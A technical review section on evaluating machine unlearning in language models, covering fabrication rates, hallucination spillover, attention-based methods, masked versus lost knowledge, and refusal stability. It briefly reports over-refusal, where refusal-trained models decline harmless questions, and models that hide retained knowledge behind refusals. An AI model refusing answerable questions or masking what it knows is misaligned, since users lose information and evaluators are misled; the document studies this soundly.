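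A tester could measure fabrication with unanswerable questions like the 20 that Gu and colleagues wrote to produce refusals. One was about the number of neurons in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. The model never knew the answers to such questions, so unlearning can't have removed them. If the original model makes up answers to 30 of 200 such questions and the unlearned model makes up answers to 90, weakened knowledge can't explain the increase. A rise in false answers to ordinary questions unrelated to the unlearned topic is harder to interpret, because unlearning may have damaged the model's knowledge of those answers too.

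### Vioxx and the disagreement over RMU

Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx. The model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO) repeated abnormal tokens, while the one unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU) invented a description of the drug that, unlike the repeated tokens, could mislead a patient.

RMU doesn't train the model on invented answers, so the model can't have learned the false description as a replacement answer. The example doesn't show how often such answers occur. Gu and colleagues report that the RMU model refused very few questions, but they don't divide the remaining answers into true, false, vague and garbled ones.

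Ko and colleagues mostly found a different failure after RMU. Nearly half of the model's answers to adjacent questions got the lowest grade, usually because the text was incomplete or unreadable. Both teams downloaded an existing RMU version of Zephyr-7B, so a difference between the models probably doesn't explain the different results.

The questions and the scoring are more likely explanations. Gu and colleagues asked about the forget material itself, while Ko and colleagues excluded questions that the forget text could help answer. For their second set, Ko and colleagues also kept only questions that the unlearned model had answered with gibberish, which would have excluded any question that led to a fluent false answer.

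Neither paper gives a fabrication rate for RMU, so a tester can't assume that the method mainly produces gibberish or mainly produces falsehoods.

### False answers on unrelated subjects

The most direct evidence of a general tendency to fabricate comes from Ye and colleagues. They extended RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of 200 real public figures, to create RWKU+. They applied seven unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, then tested the models on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark that covers general subjects.

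Two of the seven methods use direct preference optimization (DPO). One trains the model to prefer refusals over the original answers, and the other trains it to prefer invented text. AltPO is the counterfactual method of Mekala and colleagues. The table gives the non-hallucination rate, so higher is better.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent (GA) | 0.657 | 0.772 |
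| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| DPO towards invented text | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 0.706 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |

On Llama, the three methods that train on invented text each lowered the rate by at least 0.25, while GA and NPO lowered it by about 0.05. Ye and colleagues call this hallucination spillover and compare it with over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse some questions also refuses harmless ones.

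The pattern is weaker on Mistral. Plain counterfactual tuning lowered the rate by 0.113, only slightly more than DPO towards refusals, which lowered it by 0.104. The researchers also used a single random seed, so we can't tell how much the rates would vary between runs.

#### Hallucination Cost

A method that barely changes the model will cause little hallucination, but it won't forget much either. Ye and colleagues therefore divide the fall in the non-hallucination rate by the fall in accuracy on the forget set:

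$$C_h = \frac{\text{fall in non-hallucination rate}}{\text{fall in forget-set accuracy}}$$

AltPO lowered Llama's non-hallucination rate on HaluEval by 0.254 and its forget-set accuracy by 0.643. AltPO's Hallucination Cost is therefore 0.254 / 0.643 = 0.395, which means the model lost about 4 points on HaluEval for every 10 points of forgetting.

| Method | Cost on Llama | Cost on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
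| GA | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Refusal tuning | −0.35 | 0.11 |
| DPO towards refusals | −0.44 | 0.43 |
| DPO towards invented text | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| AltPO | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Two of these values differ from those printed in the paper. It gives 1.235 for plain counterfactual tuning on Llama and 0.499 for DPO towards invented text, but its accuracy figures yield 1.09 and 0.47. The methods rank in the same order either way.

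Two models can have a similar ratio of lost non-hallucination rate to lost forget-set accuracy even when one has become much less reliable. On Mistral, the ratio is 0.49 for AltPO and 0.43 for DPO towards refusals, but AltPO lowered the non-hallucination rate by 0.253 and DPO towards refusals lowered it by only 0.104. The ratios are close because AltPO also removed about twice as much forget-set accuracy. Anyone choosing a model to use should look at the non-hallucination rate as well as the ratio.

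#### What the score may be measuring

Ye and colleagues define hallucination spillover as a rise in the probability that the model's answer to a question on an unrelated subject differs from the correct one. They say they mean an increased tendency to fabricate, as distinct from general forgetting, but their formula also counts refusals, blanks and vague answers, since these differ from the correct answer too.

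The results don't fit this definition either. Under the formula, refusing an answerable question is an error, so models that refuse too much should score worse. But on Llama, both methods that train refusals scored better than the original model. Ye and colleagues suggest that over-refusal gave these models an advantage under HaluEval's scoring rules. If so, the score of 0.918 doesn't mean that the model became more truthful.

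The paper also doesn't say whether the models had to write answers or recognise hallucinations in text they were given. It describes HaluEval as a set of user queries with ChatGPT responses, which people labelled for hallucination. Such data would suit a recognition test, in which the model classifies each response as containing a hallucination or not.

If this is a recognition test, in which the model judges whether given responses contain hallucinations, the scores don't measure how often the model itself fabricates. For example, if 80% of the responses are free of hallucination, a model that always answers "no hallucination" scores 0.80 and one that always answers "hallucination" scores 0.20, though neither has invented anything. A fall from 0.708 to 0.382 could then reflect a change in which answer the model favors. Anyone relying on these figures should first check the prompts and scoring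 code.

In the study, models trained on invented text did worse on a hallucination benchmark, in most cases much worse. Finding out whether they also write more false statements about unrelated subjects would require a test of written answers.

#### Contradictory inventions

Ye and colleagues also found that counterfactual training data often contradict themselves, a problem they call knowledge conflict. One passage may say Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in Tokyo. The conflict can also be indirect, as when passages change his father and grandfather separately and produce an impossible family.

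Contradictory passages change the model's weights in opposing directions. The weight changes from two invented passages pointed in partly opposite directions in nearly half of the pairs, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages.

To remove the conflicts, the researchers created one consistent false profile for each person, generated 500 passages from it and replaced any that departed from it. Llama's forget-set accuracy fell to 0.376 with the consistent passages, compared with 0.488 for the contradictory ones, while retain-set accuracy was almost the same (0.566 and 0.572). When 10% of the passages were still contradictory, forget-set accuracy was 0.509, so forgetting improved only when all the passages were consistent.

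No HaluEval results are reported for the consistent version, so consistent training may improve forgetting without making the model less likely to invent answers elsewhere. It may also lead the model to give the same false answer each time, which users would find harder to notice.

### Counting false answers

A fabrication rate can use either of two denominators:

$$\text{overall rate} = \frac{\text{answers with a false claim}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{attempted rate} = \frac{\text{answers with a false claim}}{\text{answers that make a specific claim}}$$

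Both rates count every answer with a specific false claim, including cut-off ones. They can differ greatly when a model refuses often:

| Outcome of 200 questions | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 160 |
| Refused | 120 | 0 |
| Contains a false claim | 40 | 40 |
| Overall rate | 20% | 20% |
| Attempted rate | 50% | 20% |

The overall rate measures how often a question gets a false answer, while the attempted rate shows how far to trust the answers a model does give. Half of model C's answers are false. If it refused another 40 questions, half of which it would have answered correctly, its overall rate would fall to 10% but its attempted rate would still be 50%. A tester who reported only the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the model had become more truthful.

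For facts the model was meant to retain, the tester should also report the share of lost facts that the model replaced with false claims. In the earlier comparison of two models with 70% accuracy, this share was 5 of 60 (8%) for model A and 40 of 60 (67%) for model B. Like Hallucination Cost, this measure relates false answers to loss of knowledge, but it takes both counts from the same questions. It also isn't affected by changes in how often the model refuses questions it could never answer.

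The forget set needs separate rates, because even a model that never saw the forgotten material may invent answers about it.

#### Repeated samples

Asking each question once can't distinguish a false answer the model gives every time from one it gives occasionally. Suppose model X always gives the same false answer to 20 of 100 questions, and model Y gives a false answer to each of the 100 questions one time in five. Both have a fabrication rate of 20%. If the tester asks each question ten times, model X gives at least one false answer to 20% of the questions, and model Y to about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

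A user who repeats a question may notice model Y's errors but not model X's. The tester should therefore report three figures from the ten samples:

- the share of all answers that contain a false claim;
- the share of questions with at least one such answer;
- the share of questions where the same false claim appears in most of the answers.

Follow-up questions can also change the result. Gu and colleagues asked their refusal-trained model about the forget set, then kept asking with reworded questions. The refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth. A test that stopped after the first round would have missed this drop, though they don't report how many of the later answers were false.

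#### False claims in long answers

Counting only the false atomic claims in long answers can mislead if the answers have become shorter after unlearning. Suppose the original model makes 20 claims, two of them false, and the unlearned model makes eight, two of them false. The count is the same, but the share of false claims has risen from 10% to 25%.

Even a low share of false claims can affect most long answers. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a biography with 25 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim. At 6% per claim, the chance is 79%. False claims tend to cluster in the same biographies, so the real chances would usually be lower. The tester should report both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain at least one false claim.

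The fact-checker needs everything known about the person, including facts unrelated to the question. Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the question, the original answer and the model's output, and asked whether the output added plausible but incorrect information. A judge given only these can't tell an invented detail from a true one that appears in the answer to another question.

#### True answers with false additions

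An answer can give the requested fact correctly and then add false ones. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints two examples from NPO models that should have remembered the invented author Chukwu Akabueze. Asked for his date of birth, both correctly gave 26 September 1965, then added that he came from Lagos and that his father was a doctor and his mother a nurse. The paper calls these additions hallucinations.

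A test that searches for the correct date would pass both answers. ROUGE-L recall would also be high, at about 0.88 for the first answer, because seven of the eight words in the reference appear in the right order. Adding false text doesn't lower recall, however much the model adds. A short token limit could also hide the problem by cutting the answer off just after the date.

Some added claims are true. Both models also said that Akabueze is a Libra, which follows from his birthday. The tester has to check each added claim, and shouldn't treat agreement between two models as evidence that it is true. These two were unlearned from the same original model with almost the same method, so they could easily share an error.

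In the fixed labelling order, an answer that gives the correct fact and then adds invented details counts as fabricated, with a note that it also contains the correct fact. The results should list these answers separately, because the model still knows the requested fact and an engineer might be able to fix the problem by making the model stop sooner.

### Attention shifting

Two recent methods are meant to improve answers about forgotten material by changing the model's attention. When a model predicts the next word, attention gives each earlier word a weight that determines how much that word contributes to the prediction. To recall where Ilse Brandt was born, the model has to draw on her name.

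Tan and colleagues' method, attention shifting, reduces the weights of important words in the forget set and rescales all the weights so that they still sum to 1:

$$\hat{a}_j = \frac{a_j(1 - \lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_k(1 - \lambda m_k)}$$

Here a_j is the original weight of word j, m_j is 1 if the word is important and 0 if not, and λ is the strength of the reduction. On TOFU, the important words are mostly names, other nouns and verbs. Small added modules learn to produce the new weights. On retain text, the training slightly increases the weights of important words instead.

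The strength greatly affects fabrication. The table's second column is a worked example in which important words start with 70% of the attention. The other two columns give Tan and colleagues' results on the forget set.

| Strength λ | Attention left on important words (example) | Fall in word overlap with the forgotten answers | Answers judged to be hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 65% | 69% | 62% |
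| 0.40 | 58% | 73% | 59% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 87% | 61% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 99% | 0% |

Weak and moderate settings removed much of the original wording, but about 60% of the answers were false. The model probably had enough information to produce the right kind of answer, but not enough to find the correct one. At λ = 0.99, it no longer had enough to construct an answer. A tester who measured only word overlap would see steady progress and miss the false answers.

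At the strongest setting, Tan and colleagues removed knowledge of five authors from a Llama-2-7B model. GPT-4 found no forgotten facts or hallucinations in the model's answers. If it graded one answer to each of the 100 questions about these authors, the true rate of either could still be as high as 3%. When the researchers altered the questions, hallucinations appeared in 7% of answers to rephrased questions, 5% of answers to perturbed questions and 7% of answers to questions with added noise.

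The method did little harm to other knowledge. Accuracy on the remaining invented authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76, and accuracy on real authors and world facts fell from 0.83 to 0.80. But the paper gives hallucination rates only for questions about the forgotten authors, so it doesn't show whether the model's errors on other questions became false statements.

The printed answers suggest that the model gave nearly empty answers instead of invented ones. Asked about forgotten authors, it wrote "Nobody knows.", "nobody." and "blank." As an answer to where an author was born, "Nobody knows" is a claim about the world rather than an admission of the model's own ignorance, and it is false if her birthplace is on record. A strict fact-checker would then mark it as a fabrication, so the reported rate of 0% depends partly on how the judge treats such phrases.

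Tan and colleagues also measured how similar the unlearned models were to a model trained without the forget set. ULD scored 0.89 and attention shifting scored 0.17, with higher scores meaning more similar. A model that never saw the data often invents answers, so this measure can score a method that invents an answer such as "London" higher than one that hardly replies.

### Attention smoothing

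Zare Zade and colleagues flatten the attention weights instead of targeting particular words. They divide the raw attention scores by a temperature τ before turning them into weights. At τ = 2.3, the value they use on TOFU, weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12.

The unlearned model is trained to match a teacher's predictions on the forget set. The teacher is a copy of the original model with flattened attention. Flattening makes words that carry facts much harder for the teacher to predict, but has less effect on grammatical words such as "is" and "the". The unlearned model should therefore lose the facts but still write readable sentences.

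The table gives the results for removing 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU. Utility combines six measures on retained and general knowledge, and forgetting combines five on the forget set. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Method | Utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| NPO with KL term | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| Refusal tuning that protects retained answers | 74.2 | 61.3 |
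| Attention smoothing with KL term | 73.3 | 78.2 |
| Attention smoothing combined with that refusal tuning | 75.6 | 86.8 |

Attention smoothing remedies gibberish but may do nothing about fabrication. The researchers choose τ by raising it until the teacher starts to write gibberish and then searching below that point, which tests whether the text is readable but not whether it is true. When asked to name the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, the unlearned model answered in a complete sentence but named Yevgeny Grinch instead of Nikolai Abilov, the correct answer.

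The forgetting score rewards low word overlap, a low probability for the true answer, similar probabilities for true and false answers, text that doesn't imply the truth, and varied vocabulary. A fluent false answer can do well on all five, so the score doesn't penalise fabrication. Tan and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the settings that only partly reduced attention to important words produced the most hallucinations.

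Answers about retained people may also have become less accurate. In a test that asked about real people, Zare Zade and colleagues used a language model to check whether each answer implied the correct one. For people similar to those in the forget set, the share of answers that passed fell from 62.3% to 41.5%, while the overall utility score fell only from 61.4 to 55.8. The researchers don't report whether the other answers were false, vague or incomplete.

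Combining attention smoothing with refusal tuning addresses fabrication more directly, because it gives the model something true to write instead of an invented name. The combined version scored best on both measures among the unlearned models in the table, but the researchers don't report how often it still stated something false.

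## Telling lost knowledge from withheld knowledge

A blank, a vague answer or a refusal shows only that the model did not state the fact in reply to one prompt. A model that writes "I don't know where Ilse Brandt was born" may have lost the link between Brandt and Graz, or it may still have the link but have learned not to use it in this kind of answer. Gu and colleagues call knowledge that remains despite a refusal "masked knowledge".

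### Four ordinary checks

For each fact that the original model could give but the unlearned model doesn't, the tester can reword the question, ask a mild follow-up, change the answer format and measure the probability of the right answer. The first three tests need only ordinary use of the model, while the last requires access to the model's scores.

| Result | If the fact is in the forget set | If the fact is adjacent |
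|---|---|---|
| Right answer to a reworded question | Unlearning has blocked one wording | The fact survives, but some users will miss it |
| Right answer after a mild follow-up | An ordinary user can get the fact in two messages | The model is holding back a fact it should give |
| Right answer in another format | The fact is masked, not removed | Unlearning has damaged question answering more than the fact |
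| Right answer never written, but still more probable than comparable wrong ones | Some of the fact remains | The fact is weaker, and a little retraining may restore it |
| No sign of the fact in any check | Removal is plausible but not proved | The fact is probably lost, and the model would have to learn it again |

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to remove 170 claims made in computer science papers from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the same claims and used only one set for unlearning. After gradient ascent (GA) with a retain loss, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on that set, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other.

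The contrast was greatest on true/false questions, where the model got 67.3% of the trained wordings wrong and none of the other wordings. This figure may exaggerate the effect. In the printed examples, the first statement about a claim is true and the second is false. If the trained and untrained wordings follow that pattern, a model that had only learned to answer "False" would give the same result. Without the true/false questions, the error rates are 36% on the trained wordings and 14% on the others, so most of the forgetting still did not carry over.

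Asking in another language is a stronger form of rewording. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026), a model learned invented facts in German and scored 90 out of 100 on German questions about them. Unlearning the facts in German lowered the score by 86 points, but unlearning them in English lowered it by 41.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models the WMDP biology questions, then asked them to reconsider without saying whether the first answer was right.

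| Method | Llama-3-8B, first answer | Llama-3-8B, reconsidered | Zephyr-7B, first answer | Zephyr-7B, reconsidered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 25.0% | 41.5% | 24.9% | 28.9% |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 24.9% | 47.8% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 26.9% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 29.2% |

On Llama, the GA and NPO models gave answers that looked like guesses until they were asked to think again. On Zephyr, models unlearned with the same methods recovered little, so a tester can't predict the result from the unlearning method. When Pan and Wang told the Llama RMU model that an answer was wrong, it changed the answer in only 18% of cases, compared with almost 100% for the original model. This stability doesn't prove that RMU removed the knowledge, because, as Pan and Wang suggest, the model may instead have become rigid in its answers.

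Telling a model that its answer is wrong also helps it by ruling out one option. With four options, a model that knows nothing but guesses again after an error would score 50% (25% plus a third of the remaining 75%). The GA model on Llama scored 59% in that version of the test, nine points above this baseline, so its score is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it appears.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models, of 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. They then trained the models to unlearn the answers to questions about some of the other people, without using the biographies. In the smallest model, GA reduced accuracy on questions about these people's employers to below 20%. The researchers also tested the models in another format, by giving them the start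 of a biography and having them fill in the missing detail. Refusal training had taught the models to answer questions with "I don't know", but their accuracy on the biography task never fell below 98%.

GA did damage the biographies, but less for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often in training. For the same drop in question answering, the smallest model kept about 20 points more biography accuracy for these people. Larger models showed a wider gap between the two formats. The models are tiny by current standards, though, and the researchers scored them by word overlap.

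Their results also show collateral damage. For people in neither the forget set nor the retain set, question answering dropped by 25%, while biography completion dropped by only 10%. A tester who used questions alone would have counted some facts as lost even though the model could still state them.

A correct answer in a new format, such as multiple choice, may not show that a model still has the knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes a test on Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented. Training the model on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors raised its accuracy on questions about the others, whom it had never encountered. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess, so accuracy above the 25% expected from random guessing doesn't always mean that the model knows the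 facts.

**The probability of the right answer.** A low probability is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose the unlearned model gives "Graz" a probability of 0.02 after "Ilse Brandt was born in", down from 0.70. The tester can put the names of invented people in the same sentence, choosing names that sound similar, and compare:

$$D = \ln \frac{P(\text{Graz} \mid \text{Ilse Brandt})}{P(\text{Graz} \mid \text{invented people})}$$

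If the invented people get 0.001 on average, D is 3.0, and the model still connects Graz with Brandt, although it will rarely give Graz as the answer. If they also get 0.02, D is 0, and the model connects Graz only with Austrian-sounding names in general. A strongly negative D is also a warning, because a model that makes Graz unusually unlikely only for Brandt must still carry some information about her. Because D varies with the names and sentences used, the tester should average it over several of each.

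In a different probability check, Krishnan and colleagues showed OLMo-7B a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. For facts common in the training data, this measure did not drop below 99%, even where the written answers had got worse. The prompt they describe contains only correct answers from the forget set, so a model that favours "True" whatever the answer would also pass. Testing each question with a false answer as well would identify such a model.

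Paul and colleagues recorded the negative log-probability of the right answers to 50 open questions. The mean rose from 1.39 to 2.59 after GA with a retain loss. If these are averages per token, a typical token's probability fell from about 25% to 7.5%. The model's knowledge had weakened, but without figures for wrong answers we can't tell how much of it remained.

Deliberate extraction can recover more knowledge than any of these checks. Xiang and colleagues used it to restore 50% of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90% in another.

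### Refusals that hold and refusals that don't

Gu and colleagues made the most detailed study of what unlearned models admit to not knowing. They tested nine methods on the WMDP biology questions:

- IDK+AP, a form of refusal tuning from Yuan and colleagues that also protects the answers to retained questions;
- RMU, its variant BLUR, and ME+GD, which makes the model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible;
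- GA, NPO, a version of each that is designed to resist later retraining, and SimNPO.

Most of the results are for Zephyr-7B. The paper calls its second model Llama-3-8B in some places and Qwen3-8B in another.

The rejection rate is the share of forget questions that the model refuses to answer in free text. For each refusal, the researchers then asked whether the model was really sure that it didn't know, and told it to reply only yes or no. Stability is the share of refusals that survive this:

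$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{refused both times}}{\text{refused the first time}}, \qquad \text{two-round rate} = \text{rejection rate} \times \text{stability}$$

The two-round rate is therefore the share of all questions that the model refuses twice.

| Model | Rejection rate | Stability | Two-round rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 83% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 14% | 0.19% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 76% | 6.64% |
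| ME+GD | 3.58% | 87% | 3.10% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 75% | 45.42% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 98% | 63.00% |

Adding "I don't know" training to RMU raised the rejection rate from 1.36% to 63.41%, but the model abandoned well over half of those refusals as soon as the user expressed doubt. With ReVa, the researchers' own method, the model refused slightly less often but maintained three quarters of its refusals.

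A model can abandon a refusal without leaking the fact. The follow-up question doesn't request the answer again, so a reply of "No" only retracts the earlier claim of ignorance. To test for a leak, the tester has to ask the original question again and check the reply, which might be the right answer, a wrong one or another refusal.

The scoring of the second round also needs checking before reuse. As the paper describes it, the phrase search that detects refusals counts a bare "No." as a refusal, and the researchers apply the same search to the second reply. There, "No." means that the model is not sure it doesn't know, so it has backed away from its refusal. If the code works as described, it would count some abandoned refusals as stable.

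### How ReVa works

ReVa makes an RMU model refuse by using the model's activations on 20 unanswerable questions. The prompts include a strict instruction to admit uncertainty, and the researchers record the activations at the last token before the reply begins. They average these activations over the questions to get a vector r for each layer.

Training then moves the activations on forget text towards that vector:

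$$L_{\text{ReVa}} = \text{mean over tokens of } \lVert M(x) - c\,r \rVert^2$$

M(x) is the activation at the chosen layer and c is a scale factor. RMU uses the same loss but replaces r with a random vector. A heavily weighted retain term limits changes on encyclopedia text. The procedure takes about 6 minutes on two GPUs, compared with 211 minutes for IDK+AP.

Layer 18 worked best overall of the four layers the researchers tried, while layer 24 gave a rejection rate of only 43%. They chose the layer using the same measures they report, which may slightly inflate the results.

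ReVa doesn't work without RMU. When it was applied directly to the original model at layer 18, the rejection rate was 2.43% and multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 64.73%.

The ReVa model retained its general knowledge well, answering 1,592 world-knowledge questions correctly, against 1,591 for the original. When asked whether its own answers to common-sense questions were reasonable, it answered yes 91% of the time, up from 88%, though a model that always answers yes would score 100%. Gu and colleagues don't report how often it refuses harmless biology questions, where unwanted refusals are most likely.

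### Why refusals with high accuracy point to masking

A model that has lost the knowledge in the forget set should score near chance on multiple-choice questions about it. If it refuses to answer in free text but still picks the right options, it has kept the knowledge and only its free-text answers have changed.

After IDK+AP training, Gu and colleagues' second model refused 15% of the free-text questions, and only 35% of those refusals held. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%, so the training had taught it to refuse some questions but removed almost none of its knowledge.

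The two rates don't show which facts the model masks, however. If a model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, the share of answers it knows is

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

which is about 61% for an accuracy of 70.7%. The 15% of questions that IDK+AP refused could, in principle, all fall among the 39% it never knew. Had it refused 60%, at least 21% of the questions would have to be both known and refused (60 + 61 − 100). With lower rates, the tester has to match the two tests question by question and count the facts that the model refuses in one and gets right in the other.

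*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* separates forgetting from refusal in an experiment on a model that reads images and text. The full method trains the model to refuse and lowers the probability of the words that carry the answer. Without the second part, the model still refused fluently but chose the right answer to 50% of multiple-choice questions. With both parts, that fell to 15.83%.

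That figure is below the 25% expected from guessing, which could be a problem because if the model always ranked the right answer last, anyone could find it by picking the least likely option. The researchers therefore checked how often the right answer took each of the four ranks. It came first in 15.83% of cases, second in 30%, third in 30% and last in 24.17%, so always picking the same rank would do little better than chance.

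### The decoy test

A model that often chooses "I don't know" as the fifth option, E, may be responding to the option's position rather than its meaning. Replacing "I don't know" with a decoy, Gu and colleagues' remark about the weather in California, can test this. A model that chose E for its meaning should then stop choosing it.

The NPO versions of Zephyr and the second model did not stop. The second model's NPO version chose "I don't know" for 71.0% of the questions and the decoy for 71.1%, up from 12.1% and 2.4% before unlearning.

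The table compares methods on Zephyr with the options shuffled, where pure guessing would pick either text 20% of the time.

| Model | "I don't know" | Irrelevant sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% | 6.18 points |
| IDK+AP | 22.36% | 19.61% | 2.75 points |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% | 2.81 points |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% | 0.90 points |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% | 1.59 points |

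With just under 1,300 questions, a difference of up to about 3 points could be due to chance. Only the original model clearly preferred "I don't know" to nonsense. Even IDK+AP, which was trained largely to answer "I don't know", showed little preference either way.

ReVa does no better in this format. With "I don't know" fixed as option E, the model that refused 61% of the free-text questions chose it only 7.18% of the time according to one of the paper's tables and 3.18% according to another. It chose the irrelevant sentence 3.5% of the time. Testers who want to know whether a model will admit ignorance to users should therefore test it in the format those users will use.

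### Is an invented answer dishonest?

Gu and colleagues count a model's answer about forgotten material as dishonest if the model confidently restates the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or admits ignorance but drops the admission when the user rewords or repeats the question. Under this definition, the RMU model's made-up account of Vioxx is dishonest. So is the arbitrary output of a model that unlearning has scrambled, unless the model acknowledges that it can't answer.

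There is a good case against using the word "honesty" this way. Honesty usually means saying what you believe, so someone who misremembers a birthplace isn't being dishonest. If unlearning has made "Linz" the model's best answer, the model may contain nothing that marks it as wrong. It can report a gap in its knowledge only if it can detect one, and the forget losses of GA, NPO and RMU don't train it to do that. A string of repeated tokens asserts nothing, so it can't be dishonest either.

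The four checks can help decide which description fits. A model that writes "Linz" but reliably picks Graz from a list still has the fact but gives a different answer, which is much closer to dishonesty. If Graz scores no higher than the alternatives in any format, "fabrication" describes the answer without assuming anything about what the model has retained.

The definition is useful for deciding which models to release. A false birthplace misleads users whatever its cause, so an admission of ignorance is better. But the definition judges honesty by how an answer is worded, so a model could meet much of the standard by learning to refuse every question on a topic, including those it could still answer.

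*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* sets a stricter standard called honest ignorance. The model must no longer favor the right answer over the others, must say that it lacks the information, and must answer everything else as before. This standard rules out masked knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the model refuses because the fact is gone, since the method trains forgetting and refusal separately on data about the same people.

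The evidence is mixed on whether ReVa's refusals depend on the model having lost the knowledge. ReVa produced hardly any refusals in a model that still had the knowledge, which fits that idea. But the unlearned model stopped saying it didn't know when "I don't know" was a listed option. A more direct test would use facts from the forget topic that survived unlearning. A model that can tell what it has lost should answer questions about those facts and refuse the rest. If it refuses both equally often, it has only learned to recognise the topic.
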